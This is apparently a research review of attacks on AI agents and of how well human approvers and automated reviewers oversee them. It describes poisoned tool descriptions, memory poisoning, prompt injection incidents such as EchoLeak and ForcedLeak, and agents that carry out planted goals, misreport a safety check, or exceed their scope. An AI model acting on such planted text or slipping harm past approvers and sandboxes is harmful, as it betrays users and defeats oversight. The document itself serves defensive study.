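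Pr(model picks tool i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

Here xᵢ is 1 if tool i has one version of the field and 0 if it has the other, γᵢ is the advantage of the tool's place in the list, and β is the effect of the field. If two tools have equally good places, the odds in favour of the one with x = 1 are e^β to 1. Among the statistically clear effects, the median size of β was 3.82 for parameter schemas (odds of about 46 to 1) and 1.48 for server names (about 4 to 1). Tools also tended to get more use when their descriptions explained the parameters.

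Renaming a single parameter can change which tool an agent picks. When Li and colleagues renamed an email tool's "to" field "recipient_id", models chose it over an otherwise identical tool only 1% to 10% of the time. When they named the field "receiver" instead, models chose it 35% to 51% of the time. They attribute the lower rate to "recipient_id" suggesting an internal identifier, when the request contained an email address. That would be a sensible inference for a model to make, and a name can have this effect without anyone intending it. Among 169 published tools named send_email, Li and colleagues found 78 different sets of parameters.

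Metadata seems to matter most when several tools fit the request. When a request asked for a copy to go to a second person and only one tool could do that, all five models picked that tool, even when it came second in the list.

Suppose an approver is checking each action of an agent that a user has asked to upload a quarterly report and email the link to a colleague. Two connected servers offer an upload tool, one run by the user's company and the other by an outside firm. The agent normally uses the company's. The outside firm then rewrites its tool's description to explain each parameter more fully. The new text is accurate and contains no instructions to the model. On the next run, the agent picks the outside firm's tool. It uploads the right file and emails the link to the right colleague, but a copy of the report is now on a server that the user never meant to use.

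After the agent chooses a tool, every call looks ordinary. The approval prompt for the upload shows the correct file, and the prompt for the email shows the correct recipient. To catch the mistake, the approver has to see which provider will run the upload and know which one the user wanted. If the prompt omits the provider, the good and bad uploads look identical. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (2026) calls this error misbinding and attributes it to the lack of a mandatory mechanism in the client for tying a request to the intended provider. Completing the task is no evidence that the agent used the right provider, so *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), a study of tools offered by web pages, scores use of a malicious tool separately from completion of the user's task.

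A description can also contain instructions about other tools. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) took the toolsets of 45 real servers and added a poisoned tool in each of 1,348 test cases. The poisoned tool never has to run, because the model has already read its description. In one example, the description states that outgoing emails must go to a different address. When the user asks the agent to email John, the agent calls the genuine email tool with that other address as the recipient.

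Across 20 model configurations, the planted action appeared in 36.5% of valid runs on average. Attacks that altered the arguments of a call the user wanted succeeded 46.7% of the time. Attacks that made the agent call a different tool succeeded 36.7% of the time when the user's request matched the poisoned tool's supposed purpose, and 26.7% when it did not. Every model refused in fewer than 3% of cases. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to current models. But Gong and colleagues found a similar pattern in much newer models, which were easier to steer into a wrong version of the user's task than into an unrelated task.

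### Stored memory and earlier conversation

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an email containing a false claim that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the preference might leak every invoice from then on, long after the email has left its context.

To measure this, they strung AgentDojo tasks together into 155 sequences. Each task was a separate session, which the agent began with a fresh context and whatever its memory system retrieved. In the main experiment, they added planted text to one tool result in the first session and did not intervene again. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna on the 93 sequences whose tasks were all of one kind, such as banking. For the last column, another model rewrote the planted text over several rounds to suit each memory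 system.

| Memory system | Runs in which the text entered memory | Later tasks in which memory returned it | Runs in which the agent later carried out the planted goal | Same, with tuned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 38.7% | 66.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 14.5% | 39.8% |

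Four of the five systems stored the text almost every time. They differed much more in how often they returned it. With most of them, the agent acted on the text about a quarter of the time when it was returned. Counted by task, the untuned text took effect in 8% to 21% of later sessions. The text sometimes spread, because when an agent acted on it, the memory system also saved a record of that session, which could create new entries with the same instruction.

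These agents started with empty memories, which probably made the attack easier. Yang and colleagues also tried it on agents that already had about 50 ordinary conversations in memory and were given a mix of tasks. The planted goal then appeared in at most 5.3% of later tasks. Letta's agents never carried it out, but with Memora it appeared at least once in 45.2% of runs.

Earlier studies of memory attacks reported higher success rates under less realistic conditions. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that one study with success rates above 70% on most datasets relied largely on idealized settings. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticizes another because its attack required the agent to store the same text hundreds of times. The result from Yang and colleagues is more worrying because their attack needed only a single exposure.

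It also weakens the case for monitors that read a whole trajectory. In the earlier invoice example, such a monitor could see the vendor's note and trace its influence. If the note had arrived last month, the monitor would see only a preference saved from it, loaded at the start of the session. Unless the memory system recorded where that preference came from, the monitor couldn't distinguish it from one the user had expressed.

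The source of a memory seems to matter. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents that answered 91% to 97% of questions correctly with clean memories. Poisoned memories shifted 55% to 67% of their answers toward the attacker's target. Entries from tool results or other agents did more damage than entries from the user. The experiment measured answers, so it doesn't necessarily show a change in which tools the agents would call.

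An agent that refuses to act on a planted memory may still leave it in place. *Bad Memory* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 found a planted rule promoting a brand, recognized it as an injection and declined to follow it. But it left the deletion to the user, so the rule was still there in later sessions. In another test, GPT-5.2 never carried out the planted action but moved the text to a different file without identifying it as malicious. Each condition had only ten trials, so these results are best read as examples.

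False information can lead an agent to act unsafely even if it contains no instructions. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,072 simulated work scenarios, divided into 16 groups of 67. GPT-5.4, acting as judge, rated 77.9% of the runs in the misleading-context group unsafe, the highest figure for any group. The average over all scenarios was 47.1%.

In one of these scenarios, an agent has to prepare a status update for a building permit. According to a summary, the building has passed every inspection, but the inspection records show that it still needs a second fire-safety check. In the run that Jia and colleagues describe, the agent opened the records and then wrote a note saying it had found no discrepancy. The simulated user replied that the agent should update the permit if the check had found nothing, and the agent moved the permit to final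 closeout. Its own false note had become a reason to go ahead, and an approver who saw only the note and the last call would have thought the check was complete.

The 77.9% figure does not isolate the effect of false information. A second model played a user who pressed the agent to hurry, and the experiment compared trusting standing instructions with cautionary ones, rather than true summaries with false ones. Of 170 unsafe runs from all 16 groups, Jia and colleagues attributed 40 mainly to pressure from the user and 29 mainly to misread context. The verdicts are also somewhat uncertain, since individual human raters agreed with GPT-5.4 in 78% of comparisons.

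### How far the rates carry over

All of these rates depend on how hard the attacker tries. On AgentDojo, a single attempt at an incorrect goal succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 13.7% of the time, and at least one of three attempts succeeded 32.4% of the time. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test with human attackers, a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

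Only half a percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants beat it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. For every model, successes kept growing roughly in proportion to attempts. However, participants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound on the models' vulnerability within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen.

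Attacks also transfer unevenly between models. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. About 53% worked on Qwen3 VL 235B and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had originally beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A model can therefore look safe because the test used attacks developed on weaker models. It can also look less safe than other models because the attacks were developed against it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes results from an automated attacker that the security company Gray Swan had trained against Claude models, and cautions readers about using those results to compare models.

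Attacks also don't always transfer between channels. When Wang and colleagues moved planted instructions from InjecAgent's tool results into tool descriptions, the success rate on Qwen3-8B with reasoning was 0.1%. Text written specifically for descriptions achieved 41.8% on the same model. By contrast, the memory attacks that Yang and colleagues had tuned on GPT-5.6 Luna also had strong effects on three other models. A low success rate may therefore mean either that the agent is robust or that the attack was poorly adapted.

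These experiments also don't show whether an approver would have noticed anything wrong. Dziemian and colleagues came closest to measuring this by scoring whether the agent's final reply concealed the attack. When Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action, its reply met the scenario's criteria for concealment about 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Claude Opus 4.5. But an approver sees the proposed call, not the final reply. The call would show the payment of 51 or the refund of $1,074.99, and none of these experiments tested whether a person would check the amount against the records.

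## Experiments with people who approve agent actions

An approver can let a harmful action through by approving the request without reading it, or by reading it carefully and finding nothing wrong because the request does not show the problem. An approver who has stopped reading needs fewer or shorter requests, but one who lacks evidence needs more to read.

### Approving without looking

The largest experiment on approvers tested whether they were paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a plainly dangerous command. Only the text was different, so approving it didn't run anything dangerous.

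143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, while Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The danger was visible in the command itself, so testers could refuse the command without knowing the agent's earlier steps. The experiment therefore measured whether people read and understood what they approved, not whether they could tell that an agent had been steered when its request looked ordinary.

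The results also suggest that a tired approver adds little to a classifier. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw only a few doubtful requests a day might do better, but the experiment did not test that.

One reason to be careful with these figures is that Anthropic sells the classifier as part of Claude Code and published the study to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The study does not report how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands, so readers cannot add up the two error rates for either. If the testers refused harmless prompts about as often as Claude Code's users refuse prompts in general, 3% of the time, their two error rates would add up to about 0.89, compared with 1 for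 guessing. Anthropic also does not report whether it chose at random when the dangerous prompt appeared, and testers who saw it late may have differed from the others. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post named after Anthropic's article, accepts that approvers get tired but points out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

The testers were probably also less careful than they would have been with their own files. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews earlier laboratory studies of browser security warnings. In one, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to click through a warning, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In another, 53% of all participants ignored a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own login details did.

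Akhawe and Felt then measured how people responded to 25.4 million warnings in ordinary browsing. Users clicked through 9% to 23% of warnings about malware and phishing. They clicked through 33.0% of warnings about failed security certificate checks in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. People evidently heed some warnings. The malware and phishing warnings were almost always right, whereas a failed certificate check often means only that a server is badly set up. People also paid less attention to warnings they saw more often. Chrome repeated its certificate warning on every visit, while Firefox by default remembered that the user had accepted the site, which may account for some of the gap.

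People also learn to accept requests that look familiar. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool different versions of a consent dialog. The more a version resembled a software licence agreement, the more blindly people accepted it. Approval prompts for agents look much alike and usually concern something harmless, so people seem likely to learn the same habit from them.

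### Looking without the evidence

In an example that Willison gives, a software package comes with instructions to download some model files before running its tests, and the program that downloads them steals data. An approver sees what looks like a routine set-up command and would have no reason to refuse it, even after reading it carefully.

People can also do a lot of checking without finding the evidence they need. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised AI agents on tasks that included hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They sometimes misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially.

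Hossain and colleagues tested directly how much the evidence in a prompt matters. They asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny 12 proposed actions each, 960 decisions in all. Half of the actions violated the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces:

- **Conventional prompt:** a short description of the action.
- **Exact arguments:** the description plus the precise arguments of the tool call.
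- **Chronological log:** all of the above, plus the user's original instructions and a list of everything the agent had done, in order.
- **Consent ledger:** the same facts as the log, organized around the consequence of the action.

The ledger shows the user's restriction word for word, the exact action, and a sentence or two on what the action would do in light of the earlier steps. In the invoice case, it shows that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It does not label this a violation, so the approver still has to compare the action with the restriction.

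| Interface | Bad actions approved | Good actions approved | Sum of error rates | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 0.63 | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 0.53 | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 0.45 | 38.6 s |
| Consent ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 0.38 | 33.2 s |

The total variation bound sets a minimum for the sum of error rates. Adding arguments, instructions and history can lower that minimum, but the ledger cannot lower it further because it contains the same facts as the log. If the drop from 0.45 to 0.38 is real, people with the ledger used the evidence better and came closer to the same minimum.

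That last drop may be due to chance. After adjusting for task type, task length and trial order, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced approvals of bad actions by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% credible interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, which includes zero. They did not preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory.

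The evidence that information helps is stronger. Participants approved bad actions in 66 of 120 cases with the conventional prompt and in 39 of 120 with the log. But the first two interfaces did not show the user's instructions, and a person approving their own agent's actions would normally know what they asked for. The conventional prompt may therefore work better in practice than it did here, at least while the user remembers the restriction.

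The ledger's better organization did not measurably help in difficult cases where a violation depended on a connection across several steps. People approved 7 of 30 bad actions with either the log or the ledger. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may be too compressed to convey a chain that runs through several files. With only 30 decisions for each interface, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

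Approvers also missed local violations, which can be recognized without any history. They approved 10 of 40 with the full log and 7 of 40 with the ledger, about a fifth overall, even though these volunteers had nothing to do but review actions.

The approvers also saw far more violations than an ordinary user would. If only one action in 1,000 were bad and the error rates stayed the same, approvers would wrongly refuse about 175 to 190 good actions for each bad one they stopped, with any of the four interfaces. Approvers stopped more bad actions with the better interfaces, but their wrong refusals rose in about the same proportion. People who hardly ever see a violation would probably refuse fewer actions, though, both good and bad.

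More evidence also takes longer to read. At the median times in the table, 100 approvals would take about 27 minutes with the conventional prompt and 55 minutes with the ledger. Participants' workload ratings on a standard questionnaire rose from 27.3 to 43.0. Each volunteer made only 12 scored decisions in a session of about 20 minutes, whereas Anthropic's testers performed worst after 50 prompts. Nobody knows whether people would still pay attention to the ledger after that many.

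### Evidence that comes from the agent

The ledger is designed to use a trusted record of the agent's actions rather than the agent's own account of them. In the user study, every statement that participants saw was assumed to be correct. An interface that relies on the agent's account can mislead the approver in the same way the agent was misled.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent could not find a youth price and estimated one, and only three participants noticed. Another participant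 saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

In the second study, participants judged answers that the agent had already produced. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Checking whether the process seems reasonable is a poor test for a steered agent, because an agent can follow a reasonable process when it looks up a refund, finds the wrong amount in a buyer's message and pays it.

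The third study compared Magentic-UI's usual display with a new one that showed the task's requirements, whether the agent had met each one, and the assumptions it had made. Participants judged 48 answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Usual display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
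| Average confidence when they missed one (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster with the new display, but they were hardly more accurate, and they were more confident when they were wrong. The samples were small, and only the difference in confidence has a 95% interval that excludes zero, and only barely.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the display's green check marks contributed to the false confidence. The researchers wrote the display's annotations by hand, following the agent's own reasoning, so when the agent wrongly believed that it had met a requirement, the display showed a check mark. If a false document had steered the agent, the display would have put a check mark beside the false claim.

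In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 participants each work through three of nine scenarios with agents that had actually been compromised. In one, hidden text in a job applicant's CV changed how an agent ranked the candidates. In another, text in a tool's description led an AI travel agent to inflate prices so that the user would choose a particular vendor. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and counted "unsure" as noticing.

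Among participants who saw a single warning at the start, 8.6% noticed something wrong, compared with 20.0% of those who saw a reminder beside every reply and 25.0% of those interrupted by an alert when the agent's output was suspicious. Li and colleagues reported that only 2.7% correctly identified the attack.

The percentages appear to count tasks rather than people, since 85 of the 303 participants noticed something at least once. The paper's description of its method also puts about 100 people in each of the three groups, but its results give 183, 60 and 60. The comparison between warnings is therefore less reliable than the overall finding that people usually noticed nothing.

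Most worryingly, the interrupting alert stopped people mid-task and made them acknowledge a problem, yet three quarters of the time they later reported nothing unusual. The alert helped much more in some scenarios than in others.

| Scenario | Noticed with the single warning | Noticed with the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Travel booking | 7.9% | 15% |
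| Email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the differences to the cost of checking. A person can see that a cover letter is poor by reading it, but to discover an inflated fare they have to find the real price somewhere else. The alert got their attention and left them to find the evidence themselves. (If the group sizes in the results are right, only about 20 people saw each scenario with the alert, so the exact percentages mean little.)

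Warnings also led many people who missed the attack to trust the agent more, and some said the alerts had made them feel safer. Li and colleagues conclude that technical experts are easier to deceive. With the single warning, experts noticed something in 6.8% of cases and other participants in 9.6%, but that difference could easily be chance. Akhawe and Felt, however, also found signs that technically skilled people ignored browser warnings more often.

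People in the experiment rarely became suspicious. Suspicion is a different measure from the approval rates in the other studies, because someone might feel uneasy and approve anyway, or refuse for an unrelated reason.

### When to ask

If people get tired of prompts, one response is to ask them less often but at better moments. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat this as a scheduling problem. Suppose the user has confirmed that everything up to step i is correct, and the agent will next ask for confirmation after step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task is:

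T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × V(j) + Σₘ P(first error at step m) × [D + F + R + V(m − 1)]

C is the time the user needs to check the work at step j. V(j) is the shortest expected time to finish from there if the work is correct. The sum covers every step m, from i + 1 to j, at which the first error might have happened. If there is an error, the user takes time D to trace it and F to explain the fix, the agent takes R to redo the work, and the task continues from the last correct step. A program works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule with the lowest expected time.

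For example, suppose a task has five steps that succeed 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85% of the time, and that checking, tracing and redoing a step each take one unit of time. Once the user has confirmed step 1, the best schedule is to confirm again after steps 2, 3 and 5. The user then checks the unreliable second step immediately and the last two steps together.

Zhou and colleagues tested scheduled checks with 48 people supervising simulated agents that shopped online, edited images or played a cooking game. Nearly all the runs contained an error. On average, people finished a task in 229 seconds with scheduled checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took with a single check at the end. Each check was also quicker, because there were fewer steps to review. Thirty-nine participants preferred the scheduled checks.

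Almost all of the benefit came from catching errors that occurred early in the task. Scheduled checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. This is some reason to check an agent soon after it reads something unreliable, before it does much work based on it. In the invoice case, that would mean checking the agent's work when it starts copying rows into report.csv, several steps before it asks to send the file.

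But the schedule is designed to save time, and it relies on people recognizing errors when they see them. Once the user confirms a step, the model treats everything before it as correct, so confirming a steered step ends the search for the mistake. Even without an attacker, participants in a preliminary study missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could add compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

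The earliest useful time to ask a person for approval is after the agent has made a plan but before it acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now a very old model. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both and some could do neither. The agent's initial plan was flawed in three of the six tasks.

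People were poor at recognizing the flawed plans. Among those who could not edit them, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan to produce a correct result. Letting people edit plans did not make their trust more accurate, and it slightly lowered the plans' average quality because participants introduced mistakes into correct plans.

Involvement did help in two tasks, for different reasons. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The agent's plan put both transactions in one step, but the agent carried out only one action per step, so it left one out. In the trip task, the plan was correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the user's request. The table shows how often the final result was correct.

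| What the participant could do | Currency task (flawed plan) | Trip task (flawed action) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 6% |
| Approve or correct each action | 0% | 23% |
| Edit the plan | 10% | 3% |
| Both | 13% | 22% |

Approving each action helped with the trip because the wrong itinerary appeared in a proposed action, where a careful person could compare it with the request. It did not help with the currency task because the agent never proposed the missing transaction, so there was nothing to refuse. Editing the plan helped a few people restore the transaction but could not prevent a mistake the agent made later. Even with the kind of involvement that helped in each task, most participants still got the wrong result.

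## What usage records and incident reports show

People in an experiment know they are being studied. Two companies that sell coding agents have published some figures on how users respond to approval prompts during ordinary work, but the figures don't show which approvals were mistakes.

### How often people approve

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, it put the figure at 97%. Anthropic does not say which period or users either figure covers, so the difference may not be a trend.

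Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. Its experiment with 1,053 testers supports that reading, but the approval rate alone does not. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 prompts are for bad actions. A careless user who refuses 3% of prompts at random will, on average, stop fewer than one of the 10. A careful user might refuse all 10, plus 290 harmless actions they want done differently. Both approve 97%. A user who refused only the 10 bad actions would approve 99.9%. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

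Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, a much higher rate than for single commands, which suggests that they don't approve everything they are shown. But a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does, and many rejections may mean only that the user preferred another approach. The rejection rate also doesn't show that people would recognize a steered plan, and most participants in the experiment by He and colleagues trusted the flawed plans.

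Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything that runs through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything. It is unclear from Anthropic's wording whether the 5% and 43% are percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. In the second, about 24% of active users have a broad rule.

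Also, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Similarly, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that at OpenAI, a "sizable minority" of Codex users allowed every command beginning with the word "python".

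A command that runs under such a rule never prompts the user and does not count toward the 97%, so the approval rate understates how much agents do without anyone objecting. It also covers an unusual mix of actions, because users tend to write rules for whatever they are most tired of approving.

Fewer prompts need not mean less supervision. According to the software company Cosmic's summary of a February 2026 Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users had moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something looked wrong. That could catch a violation that builds up over several actions and would not show in a single prompt, if the user is still watching when it happens.

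### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared the harm done in sessions with and without its automated reviewer, auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had already flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on how much harm the agent did, with 7 meaning damage such as deleting rows from a production database. It also scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

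Of the flagged sessions under manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Auto mode was optional at the time and Anthropic did not assign it at random, so the people who chose it may have had different habits or given their agents different work. Someone who often works on production systems, for example, might prefer manual approval because mistakes there do more damage, and would also have more opportunities for serious harm.

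The percentages also count only flagged sessions. Suppose the pipeline flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. It would then have found serious unrequested harm in 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 72 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, which reverses the ranking. Anthropic does not report how often the pipeline flagged sessions in each mode, or how many sessions it compared.

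It is also unclear how many of the harmful actions a person had approved. Under manual approval, a broad allow-rule lets a command run without a prompt, while auto mode sets such rules aside, so part of the difference may come from actions that nobody reviewed. That is an advantage of auto mode in practice, but that part of the difference is not evidence that people approved more harmful requests than the classifier would have.

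The comparison also doesn't separate hijacked agents from agents that made their own mistakes. Willison distinguishes these two risks and worries more about hijacking. Anthropic's examples from its own staff's use mostly involve mistakes. One agent deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. A third failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier stopped that attempt, and a person reading the request could have stopped it too, because the proposed action included the public destination.

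### What 10,000 actions looked like at OpenAI

Codex runs most actions inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. A reviewer sees an action only when the agent asks to act outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from use within OpenAI.

| What happened | Actions | Share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
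| Ran inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 | 92.8% |
| Went to the automated reviewer, which approved | 713 | 7.13% |
| Went to the reviewer, which refused; agent found a safer way | 4 | 0.04% |
| Went to the reviewer, which refused; agent stopped to ask the user | 3 | 0.03% |

With manual approval, the same work would have interrupted users 720 times instead of 3. Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative and caution that the ratios depend on the task and the user's sandbox setup. They don't report how many of the 10,000 actions were harmful, so the snapshot doesn't show whether 7 refusals were too many or too few.

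About one in 14 actions went to a reviewer. Leaving the rest unreviewed is reasonable if the sandbox limits the damage they can do. By default, Codex can read files, edit files in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it cannot use the network. An agent that has read a malicious note would therefore have to ask to leave the sandbox before it could send the user's files to anyone.

But steering can have much of its effect before the agent asks for approval. In the invoice case, if the files are in the user's folder, the agent's first approval request is to email report.csv, which already contains the raw rows.

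Suppose the vendor's note leads the agent to change a supplier's bank details in a local spreadsheet. The agent never asks to leave the sandbox, so no reviewer sees the change. A week later, the user pays an invoice using the new details. The sandbox doesn't prevent this because it restricts only the agent's own access.

This arrangement stops a harmful action only if the action crosses the sandbox boundary and the reviewer then refuses it. If harmful actions crossed as often as actions in general, 7.2% of them would cross, and even a perfect reviewer would stop only that 7.2%. The true share is probably much higher, because stealing data usually requires a network. If 80% of harmful actions crossed and the reviewer refused 90% of those, the arrangement would stop 72%. The snapshot doesn't include the share of harmful actions that cross or the share of those that the reviewer refuses, and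 an attacker who knows about the boundary can aim for harm that stays inside it.

Trębacz and colleagues raise the same limitation for a model that hides its intentions, which could act inside the sandbox "in ways Auto-review never sees". A misled model can have the same effect without hiding anything.

### An injection that approval could have stopped

Incident reports describe the sequence of events in a failure, which usage statistics leave out. They can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is, because nobody publishes a report each time an agent works without trouble. The best-documented injection cases of 2025 are also demonstrations by security researchers, who chose the systems and looked for flaws until they found one.

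Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on a user who would, by default, have had to approve each of the agent's steps. The user has connected Claude Desktop to GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, and has one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can post a bug report on a public repository, and an attacker posts one that contains instructions for an agent. The instructions reach the agent when the user asks it to look at the open reports.

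The agent's plan changes when it reads the attacker's report. It opens the private repositories, which the owner had not mentioned, and copies information from them into a proposed change to the public one, where anyone can read it. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, which used test repositories and Claude 4 Opus, the leaked information included the owner's salary and plans to move to South America.

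Claude Desktop normally asks the user to confirm each tool call. The first prompt, to read the bug reports, would have matched the owner's request. The later prompts, to read private repositories and to publish a change, should have seemed odd, because the owner had asked the agent only to look at the reports. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* says the researchers agree that developers can avoid the leak by checking the agent's actions carefully, but suspect that many users choose "Always Allow". Those users would have seen none of these prompts.

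The case would have been harder if the owner had asked the agent to fix the reported bugs. Publishing a change would then have been part of the job, and the approver would have had to read the change closely enough to notice a salary in it.

Invariant Labs proposes a rule that lets an agent use only one repository per session. Like the rule against sending after reading a file, it would block some legitimate work. GitHub (2025) later began scanning for passwords and other credentials in tool calls that involve public repositories. This prevents one of the most damaging kinds of leak, but it would probably miss other private information, such as a salary.

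### Injections with little or nothing to approve

In the EchoLeak case, the agent never proposed a consequential action. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is a first-hand account from Aim Labs, the security team that found the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents.

An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions. The employee does not have to open it. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material, and the outsider's text then influences the answer. Copilot includes private data in its reply in a form that sends the data outside the company as soon as the employee's browser displays the reply.

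Copilot had only searched for information and answered a question, so a system that asked for approval before each consequential tool call would not have prompted the employee. A useful checkpoint would have had to come earlier, when the outside email entered the context, or later, before the finished reply reached the browser. Even an employee who studied the reply might not have connected it with the email, because the attack could also keep Copilot from citing the email.

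Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished a fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers.

Noma Security found a vulnerability called ForcedLeak in Salesforce's Agentforce. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it affected companies that collect sales enquiries through a public web form. An outsider puts instructions in the form's description field, and the software stores them in the customer database with the rest of the enquiry. The instructions have no effect until an employee asks the agent to process that enquiry. The agent then does what the employee asked and also sends customer data to an outside server.

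Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* dates Salesforce's fixes to 8 September and the public announcement to 25 September. None of these accounts describes an approval step. An approval prompt could have shown customer data going out when the employee had only asked about a single enquiry. But the destination would have looked legitimate, because it was on Salesforce's own list of trusted addresses. The researchers had bought that address after its registration lapsed.

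An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly uses ForcedLeak to argue that security should depend on fixed rules for each action, including lists of permitted destinations, rather than on keeping the model from being fooled. But ForcedLeak is an awkward example, because checking the destination against the trusted list would have let the data through. A rule limiting which records an agent may send while processing one enquiry could have stopped the leak, as could a record showing that the request came from text in a public form.

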